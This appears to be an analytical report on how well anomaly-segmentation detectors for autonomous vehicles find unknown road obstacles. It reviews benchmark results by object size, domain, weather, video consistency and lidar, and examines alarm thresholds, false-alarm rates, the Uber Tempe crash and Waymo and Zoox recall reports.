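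UNO, one of the detectors tested on ISSU, has an AP of 96.3 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, 0.3 points below LARAD, the best 2026 method on that track. UNO's failures on ISSU are therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to what the newest detectors may still miss.

### Small and distant objects

An object's width in the image, *w*, depends on its real width *W*, its distance *Z* and the camera's focal length *f*, measured in pixels:

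$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

Doubling the distance halves the width and height, which leaves a quarter of the pixels. Suppose *f* is 2,000 pixels and the object is a crate 30 cm wide and high. The Mask2Former networks that Rai and colleagues tested compute features on grids at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's width and height, so one cell covers 64, 256 or 1,024 pixels. The last three columns show how many cells the crate would fill:

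| Distance | Size in the image | 1/8 grid | 1/16 grid | 1/32 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 30 × 30 pixels | 14 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 m | 12 × 12 pixels | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 m | 6 × 6 pixels | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

At 50 metres, the crate fills about half a cell on the 1/16 grid, and road fills the rest. The network can recover some detail from its finer grids, but the coarse features that help it recognize objects contain mostly road.

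The detectors that Chan and colleagues tested in 2021 often failed to flag a single pixel of a small obstacle. More recent detectors have the same weakness on ISSU. The table gives component F1 on the test photographs, after training on Indian streets:

| Object size in pixels | PixOOD | Mask2Anomaly | RbA | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 to 16 × 16 | 22.4 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| 16 × 16 to 48 × 48 | 43.6 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 51.1 |
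| 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 71.4 | 77.8 |
| Larger | 20.3 | 29.8 | 69.9 | 68.3 |

UNO's F1 on all sizes together was 27.7, lower than in any single size group, so the breakdown apparently leaves out many false alarms, though it is still useful for comparing sizes. The crate would fall into the second group at 20 metres and the first at 50. At 100 metres it would not count, because Laskar and colleagues ignore anything smaller than 7 by 7 pixels.

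Training on example outliers does not reliably help with the smallest objects. It raised EAM's F1 in that group from 12.1 to 17.2 but lowered RbA's from 16.7 to 11.9.

Every detector in the table does poorly on the smallest objects, but very large objects mainly cause problems for PixOOD and Mask2Anomaly. PixOOD scores small areas separately, so it may flag the edge of a large object and miss the middle. Mask2Anomaly classifies whole regions, but it used an older ResNet-50 backbone in this test. RbA and UNO, which classify regions with a Swin backbone, lose little on the largest objects, so the problem is mostly a weakness of particular designs.

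Pixel scores for small hazards on familiar roads have risen a great deal. *OoDDINO* reports an AP of 93.1 and an FPR95 of 0.06% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with 70.6 and 2.5% for RPL, the detector it builds on. The PEBAL score in the same comparison matches PEBAL's published result on the 100 public validation images, so *OoDDINO* probably used those images too. These images show streets much like those in Cityscapes, and the nearest hazards still count most toward AP.

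### Unfamiliar streets and cameras

Laskar and colleagues trained each detector twice, once on Cityscapes and once on 3,436 anomaly-free images of Indian streets from the same collections as the test photographs. The table compares the results for RbA and UNO, which were both also trained on example outliers. Open-mIoU, which measures how well the known classes are segmented and penalizes anomaly detection errors, again uses the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels.

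| Test images | Measure | RbA, Cityscapes | RbA, India | UNO, Cityscapes | UNO, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | AP | 56.4 | 79.1 | 55.5 | 71.4 |
| Photographs | FPR95 | 80.7% | 3.9% | 92.9% | 3.0% |
| Photographs | Open-mIoU | 11.9% | 67.8% | 12.0% | 68.4% |
| Dashcam | AP | 24.6 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 30.4 |
| Dashcam | FPR95 | 91.6% | 29.4% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| Dashcam | Open-mIoU | 3.2% | 41.7% | 6.6% | 9.8% |

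Without local training, UNO has to flag 93% of normal pixels in the photographs to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, which ruins the segmentation of the known classes. Local training nearly eliminates this problem.

A minority of anomalous pixels is much harder to detect than the rest. At a false positive rate of 5%, UNO trained on Cityscapes caught 79% of the anomalous pixels in the photographs. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* plots recall against the false positive rate for RbA and UNO. Recall reaches about 80% at a false positive rate of no more than 15%, then barely rises until the threshold is low enough to flag far more of the scene. Some of the remaining pixels belong to objects that the detector misses entirely.

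The dashcam clips are harder even after local training. They come from a cheaper camera than either training set, and their anomalies are rarer. AP for RbA trained on Indian data fell to 37.7, though rarity alone should not have lowered it below about 69. UNO did worse on the clips after local training than after training on Cityscapes. Laskar and colleagues blame the change of sensor, but the clips also show different scenes.

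PixOOD did almost equally well with either training set when scored only on the road and the anomalies. Its AP on the photographs was 92.3 after training on Cityscapes and 93.1 after training on Indian streets, and on the dashcam clips it was 84.3 and 83.1. PixOOD uses DINOv2 features, whereas embedding density, which failed on the unfamiliar roads of SegmentMeIfYouCan, used older features. It therefore seems that mainly older networks mistake an unfamiliar road surface for an object.

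However, PixOOD performs poorly beyond the road. Trained on Cityscapes, it scored an AP of 11.4 on the full photographs because it flagged many ordinary roadside things as anomalies.

Region classifiers have a different problem on unfamiliar streets, where UNO's FPR95 on the road was 90.8% after Cityscapes training, compared with 1.2% after local training. This may be because a mask for a known class covers the whole unknown object, as happened with EAM on some Lost and Found hazards. A high score on SegmentMeIfYouCan did not prevent this problem, so some of the newest region classifiers probably have it too.

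### Darkness, rain and snow

ISSU also separates images taken in clear daylight from those taken at night, at dawn, in fog or in rain. These are the results for RbA after training on Indian streets and example outliers:

| Test images | Conditions | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Day | 79.6 | 3.4% | 22.1 |
| Photographs | Adverse | 75.4 | 74.4% | 12.3 |
| Dashcam | Day | 40.8 | 23.0% | 12.0 |
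| Dashcam | Adverse | 28.6 | 74.5% | 8.6 |

On the photographs, AP falls by only four points while FPR95 rises more than twentyfold. Most anomalous pixels still stand out, but at least 5% become very hard to separate from the normal scene. A shortage of dark training images does not fully explain this, since 746 of the 3,436 training images show adverse conditions. The exact size of the change is uncertain because it was measured on only 132 adverse test photographs.

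Rai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Indian LidarSOD videos, where all their methods produced many false alarms, and even more at night.

ISSU has no snow because the snowy images available to Laskar and colleagues contained no anomalies. The extra images in SegmentMeIfYouCan include a snowstorm. In the 2021 results, the method that erases and refills patches of road had the highest AP both in the snowstorm (55.3) and at night (51.2). Without comparable snow results, we can't tell whether the 2026 detectors do better in snow. The July 2026 paper *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* still illustrates its comparison of detectors with the main Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly images.

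### Objects that stand close together

Ordinary anomaly segmentation does not separate individual objects. If three touching sheep cover 1,000 pixels each, a single patch covering all 3,000 pixels gets a perfect pixel score. It also gets a perfect component score, because the sheep form one connected component. But a car has to treat them as three objects to predict where each animal will go.

Anomaly instance segmentation requires a separate mask for each unknown object. *OoDIS* provides labels for testing this on images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Separating touching objects raised the count from 262 components to 739 objects on the anomaly track, and from 388 to 557 on the obstacle track.

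The main score is again called average precision, but it is based on a ranking of predicted objects instead of pixels. In AP50, a prediction counts as correct only if its intersection over union with a real object is at least 50%. The merged patch reaches only 33% with each sheep, so it counts as three misses and one false alarm. A stricter version averages the results for thresholds from 50% to 95%.

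The benchmark compares three ways of separating objects:

- U3HS learns a numerical description of every pixel such that pixels of the same object get similar descriptions, then clusters the uncertain pixels.
- Mask2Anomaly treats each connected patch of high anomaly scores as one object and discards patches that look like known objects.
- UGainS takes points from the areas that RbA finds anomalous and gives them to SAM, which outlines an object around each point.

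These are their AP50 scores:

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 9.0 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| UGainS | 19.2 | 46.5 | 45.8 |

Mask2Anomaly's pixel AP had been 88.7 on the anomaly track and 93.3 on the obstacle track. Pixel AP and instance AP measure different things, so the gap between them does not directly measure how many objects the model misses. The obstacle images in *OoDIS* also include the 85 night and snow images that the main track excludes. Still, a detector can evidently find most anomalous pixels without being able to separate the objects they belong to. U3HS responds to the objects in example images, but its outlines are too inaccurate to count as correct detections.

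Small objects are the hardest here too. On objects under 1,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly had an AP50 of 2.7 and UGainS had 19.9. On objects between 1,000 and 10,000 pixels, they had 53.2 and 55.3. With the camera in the earlier example, the 30 cm crate drops below 1,000 pixels at 19 metres.

UGainS scored lower than Mask2Anomaly on objects larger than 10,000 pixels (31.7 against 48.3). SAM may outline only part of a large animal when given a single point. UGainS also produces many false objects, so adding a general segmentation model does not solve the problem alone. These results date from 2024. Newer pretrained models may separate objects better, but a 2026 score on SegmentMeIfYouCan is not direct evidence that they do.

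### Obstacles that flicker from frame to frame

A detector that processes every video frame separately may flag a crate in one frame and miss it in the next. Rai and colleagues tested nine image methods and two video methods for this inconsistency, then added two video baselines of their own.

Their measure looks at a short run of frames and asks what share of the pixels that show an obstacle in every frame the detector also flags in every frame. If it misses the crate in one frame out of five, the crate contributes nothing. A detector that flags the whole image would score 100%, so Rai and colleagues compute the same share for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two:

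$$VC^* = \frac{2\,VC_{\text{obstacle}}\,VC_{\text{background}}}{VC_{\text{obstacle}} + VC_{\text{background}}}$$

Flagging every pixel gives the background a share of zero, so the combined score is also zero. The measure can still leave out small obstacles. For example, if a distant crate moves by more than its own width between frames, no pixel shows it in every frame, so it isn't counted.

The table gives this score, from 0 to 100, for some of the methods:

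| Method | Uses several frames | Lost and Found | Street Obstacle Sequences | LidarSOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | No | 52.1 | 60.2 | 37.5 |
| EAM | No | 49.3 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| RbA | No | 36.5 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| Mask2Former-Video | Yes | 35.1 | 43.1 | 20.4 |
| CC-SAM2 | Yes | 54.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 |

Using several frames does not always make detections more consistent. Mask2Former-Video, which extends Mask2Former's attention across frames, was less consistent than MaxLogit on all three datasets. HM2F-Video, one of the new baselines, combines its decoder with the image encoder from SAM 2. On Lost and Found, this lowered consistency to 32.4 and AP from 60.5 to 54.0.

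CC-SAM2, the other baseline, had the lowest FPR95 on every dataset, but it outlined objects poorly. On Lost and Found, its component F1 was 14.7, compared with 46.7 for EAM.

CC-SAM2 performed worse when given more frames. In a separate test on Street Obstacle Sequences, its AP was 65.3 with two frames, 42.6 with four and 16.9 with eight. Rai and colleagues suspect the frames are too far apart, at about three per second. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves more than four metres between frames.

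Rai and colleagues also built AsRO, a dataset of longer videos from Chinese street recordings. Its 12 sequences average almost 1,200 frames and contain obstacles such as traffic cones, tricycles and dustbins. CC-SAM2 was the most consistent of the five methods they tested on it, but it scored only 8.3, and its AP was 2.1. Obstacles make up about 0.02% of the pixels, so an AP of 2.1 is roughly 100 times what chance would give. Rai and colleagues say that video methods have an advantage on long sequences, but the longer videos also come from a different country and have rarer obstacles, so length may not be the reason.

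### Unknown objects in laser scans

A lidar scanner measures distance by sending out laser pulses, and each reflection becomes a point in a 3D scan. It works in the dark but records few points on distant objects. If neighbouring pulses are 0.35 degrees apart in both directions, the 30 cm crate gets about 24 points at 10 metres, six at 20 metres and one at 50 metres.

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* tests detectors on 70 driving sequences with labelled anomalies such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. In two sequences, the objects were already on public roads. For the other 68, the team placed objects on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic.

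Methods developed for images transferred badly to the 51 test sequences. The best AP was 5.2, from an ensemble of three networks. MaxLogit reached an AP of 0.95, and RbA reached 0.81 with an FPR95 of 100%. The networks often assigned wrong labels with high confidence. For example, one labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle with a high logit.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) raised AP to 61.3 and cut FPR95 to 3.3%. The method creates example outliers by lifting an irregular patch of the scanned road surface into a bump. Because road points vastly outnumber those of rarer classes, a small attention module learns how the logits usually behave for each class and adjusts the anomaly scores to match. On the validation set, AP was 58.7 without the module and 74.2 with it. Training only on void points gave an AP of 2.1, which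 again suggests that void is a poor source of outliers.

Li and colleagues describe their test result as more than ten times the previous best. Their comparison includes the original baselines but omits *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which presents an earlier method by most of the same researchers that was also tested on STU. Results have improved since the original baselines, but the 2026 method may not account for all of the improvement.

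Li and colleagues' method found 25.6% of the test objects with at least 50% overlap, about the same as plain MaxLogit (26.1%), but it reported fewer false objects. The published scores imply that about 40% of the objects it reported were real, compared with about 1% for MaxLogit.

Some of the remaining misses may be objects that the method detected but outlined badly. If it flags all five points of a small object and six points of the surrounding road, the overlap is 5/11, or 45%, and the object counts as missed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are often inexact. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that its method, too, remains uncertain near class boundaries, in rare classes and at long range.

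STU labels anomalies up to 150 metres away, but its scores cover only objects within 50 metres. This limit matches the range of the labels in SemanticKITTI, the main training set.

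## How would a vehicle turn anomaly scores into a decision?

A car's developer must set the alarm threshold before the car goes on the road. The developer can't use SegmentMeIfYouCan's default method for choosing it, because that method requires labels for the images being scored.

Developers can use ordinary recordings to measure how many false alarms a threshold causes, because this requires no unknown objects. The miss rate is harder to estimate because it requires labelled unknown objects, and the result holds only for similar objects on similar roads. A threshold that suits Cityscapes may also cause far more false alarms elsewhere because of domain shift.

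### What does a lower threshold cost?

Chan and colleagues counted false alarms and missed hazards in the 1,203 test images of Lost and Found. Their anomaly score was entropy, rescaled from 0 to 1. They counted a hazard as found if at least one flagged pixel touched it, and they ignored false alarms outside the road.

| Threshold | Plain network, false alarms | Plain network, misses | After outlier training, false alarms | After outlier training, misses |
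|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,349 | 218 | 8,068 | 191 |
| 0.4 | 3,214 | 377 | 4,035 | 289 |
| 0.5 | 809 | 662 | 1,215 | 415 |
| 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 327 | 613 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1,511 | 135 | 879 |

The plain network makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 0.6, but that total gives misses and false alarms equal weight. The published F1 scores imply about 1,650 hazards, so the network misses roughly two thirds of them at this threshold. Chan and colleagues list an F1 of 0.69 for this setting, but the counts give about 0.48, so the listed score is probably a mistake.

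After outlier training, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 finds 422 more hazards but adds 7,741 false alarms, about 18 for each extra hazard. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 18 times as harmful as a false alarm. Hitting a crate is probably that much worse than slowing down once for nothing. But the lower threshold produces 8,068 false alarms in total, nearly seven per image, and a car that reacted to all of them could hardly drive.

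### Filtering the flagged patches

Chan and colleagues remove many of these false alarms with a second stage called meta classification. It judges each flagged patch as a whole, using a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 m_1 + \dots + w_n m_n)}}$$

Each *m* is a measurement of the patch, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The measurements include the patch's size, the ratio of its interior to its boundary, and the average and spread of its entropy. Others describe the top class probability and its gap to the second highest. All of them come from the softmax output, so the filter doesn't use the photograph itself.

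An invented example with two measurements shows how shape can matter. Suppose *b* is −4, average entropy has a weight of 6, and the ratio of interior to boundary pixels has a weight of 0.5. Both patches have an average entropy of 0.4:

| Patch | Interior pixels | Boundary pixels | Ratio | Probability of being real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip along a kerb, 3 × 100 pixels | 98 | 202 | 0.49 | 20% |
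| Compact patch, 17 × 17 pixels | 225 | 64 | 3.52 | 54% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the filter discards the strip and keeps the compact patch. After outlier training, entropy had the most influence in the real filter.

At a threshold of 0.3, the filter had these effects:

| Network | False alarms, before and after | Misses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7,349, 412 | 218, 302 |
| After outlier training | 8,068, 290 | 191, 308 |

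The filter removes 96% of the outlier-trained network's false alarms but also discards 117 hazards that the first stage found. Most of the improvement does not depend on outlier training. With the filter, the plain network has 122 more false alarms than the outlier-trained one but six fewer misses.

These results are probably too optimistic for a new road. Chan and colleagues tested the filter on one patch at a time after training it on all the others. Lost and Found consists of video sequences, so the training patches could include the same hazard or stain from a neighbouring frame. Unlike the first stage, the filter also needs labelled examples of real hazards.

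Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2023) avoid that requirement in *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation*. Their second stage is a small network that takes the entropy map and the predicted classes as input. It is trained on Cityscapes to learn where the segmentation tends to be wrong. It can learn, for instance, that high entropy is normal where grass meets a bush. They also fine-tune the segmentation network to be uncertain about Cityscapes objects they have blurred beyond recognition.

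A learned second stage can reduce or increase false alarms, depending on the dataset. Adding the second stage to the fine-tuned network raised AP on Lost and Found from 64 to 70 and cut FPR95 from 28% to 12%. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP barely changed and FPR95 rose from 24% to 46%.

### How often would the car raise a false alarm?

A rate that looks low per image can be very high per minute. The table converts Chan and colleagues' counts for the outlier-trained network. It assumes that the camera records ten frames per second, that every frame resembles a Lost and Found image, and that each frame's alarms count separately:

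| Setting | False alarms per image | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.3, no filter | 6.7 | About 4,000 |
| Threshold 0.3, with filter | 0.24 | 145 |
| Threshold 0.6, with filter | 0.04 | 24 |

The last setting misses 619 hazards, about twice as many as the filtered network does at 0.3.

Many of these alarms would be repeats. If each stain or shadow triggered an alarm in 20 consecutive frames, 145 alarms per minute would come from about seven places on the road, which is still more than 400 places per hour.

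A car could ignore alarms that do not persist. Suppose a detector flags a crate in 80% of frames, independently each time. Requiring a detection in all of the first five frames would confirm the crate only 33% of the time, while requiring any three of the five would confirm it 94% of the time. At 10 frames per second, five frames take half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. Either rule would remove brief flickers but not a stain that the detector flags in every frame.

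The benchmarks are too small to measure the false alarm rates that matter on the road. A camera recording ten frames per second produces 1,203 images in about two minutes. A developer would need many hours of ordinary driving to find out whether a detector causes one unnecessary stop per hour or one per day.

### Is there time to run the detector?

Gummadi and colleagues timed several methods on images of 1024 by 2048 pixels, using an RTX 3090 desktop graphics card. The last column gives the distance a car covers at 50 km/h during that time:

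| Method | Time per image | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with softmax confidence or entropy | 24.5 ms | 0.3 m |
| Segmentation with their second stage | 30.9 ms | 0.4 m |
| Ensemble of three networks | 73.5 ms | 1.0 m |
| SynBoost | 1,055.5 ms | 14.7 m |

Waiting for SynBoost would more than double the stopping distance from 50 km/h, which is about 14 metres when braking at 7 metres per second squared. The simpler scores add almost no time to the segmentation.

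Newer detectors vary even more in speed. SAFe takes roughly 100 times as long per image as LARAD, although the two were timed on different graphics cards. A car's computer must also process images from several cameras and run the rest of the driving software, so detectors would probably be slower in a car than in desktop tests.

### Sensing obstacles without a list of classes

A car can also look for anything solid in its path, whatever it is, using lidar or stereo cameras like those Pinggera and colleagues used. Another option, occupancy prediction, divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates which ones contain something.

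These methods use geometry to find an object's position in three dimensions, which a car needs for braking or steering and an anomaly map doesn't provide. But they can miss a thin chain or a distant tyre because it returns few lidar points, and a drifting plastic bag may look like a solid obstacle.

A vehicle that combines two kinds of detector must still choose a threshold. Suppose each detector misses 10% of hazards, independently of the other. If the vehicle reacted when either one raised an alarm, it would miss only 1% of hazards but would have the false alarms of both. If it reacted only when both raised an alarm, it would avoid many false alarms but miss 19% of hazards. In practice, darkness, rain or distance can make both detectors fail at once, so reacting to either one would reduce misses by less than this example suggests.

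### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in detail how the software handled an object it could not identify.

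The car combined lidar, radar and cameras. Its software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians or bicyclists, or as "other" if it did not know what they were. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
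| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. It also treated every object labelled "other" as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Labelling the woman "other" therefore did not make the car drive more cautiously.

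When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert.

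The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, among other factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a crash was unavoidable.

The crash shows that an "unknown" label is of little use unless the planning software responds to it sensibly. It is not evidence that anomaly segmentation would have helped, because the car's sensors did detect the pedestrian, and pedestrians are a known class.

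### What do recalls reveal about unusual obstacles?

Manufacturers must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo and Zoox, which operate driverless taxis, have filed several recall reports about unusual obstacles or conditions, and most of the remedies were software updates.

Some of these failures occurred after the car had detected the problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a car that hit a wooden utility pole in an alley. One condition for such a collision was that the perception system had "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. Waymo does not define this score, but it apparently estimated how much harm a collision would do. The map also lacked a hard road edge around the pole.

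Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns an empty car that reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

In other cases, the software may have failed to detect the hazard at all. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. One car drove into the scene of a fire before braking hard. Zoox's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare situation in which a stopped car could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying beside it.

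Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the most relevant recall for unknown objects. It lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how the automated driving system responded to the detection, but doesn't say how many involved each problem.

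Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is similarly ambiguous about why cars entered motorway construction zones. The software failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Crash statistics confirm that automated vehicles hit such objects. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), NHTSA analysts reviewed 1,437 crashes of automated light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 144 of them, the car ran into something and no other moving vehicle was involved. Of these, 111 (77%) involved stationary or other objects, a category that includes debris and chains but also speed bumps and automatic gates. In one case, debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. The figures do not show why the cars hit these objects or whether they had detected them, and NHTSA makes no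 safety claims from the figures.

False alarms can cause crashes too. NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume* describes an investigation into sudden, unexpected braking by Zoox vehicles that led to rear-end collisions. Zoox reported that in one incident, in April 2024, its software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle then hit the car from behind.

Waymo's most recent recalls, in November 2026, concerned closed motorway lanes and directions from people controlling traffic, not obstacles (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of affected vehicles at 4,488.

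None of these recall reports mentions anomaly segmentation, but they describe the software only briefly, so Waymo or Zoox could still be using it. The closest documented equivalent is Uber's "other" class, which the software assigned to whole tracked objects rather than individual pixels.
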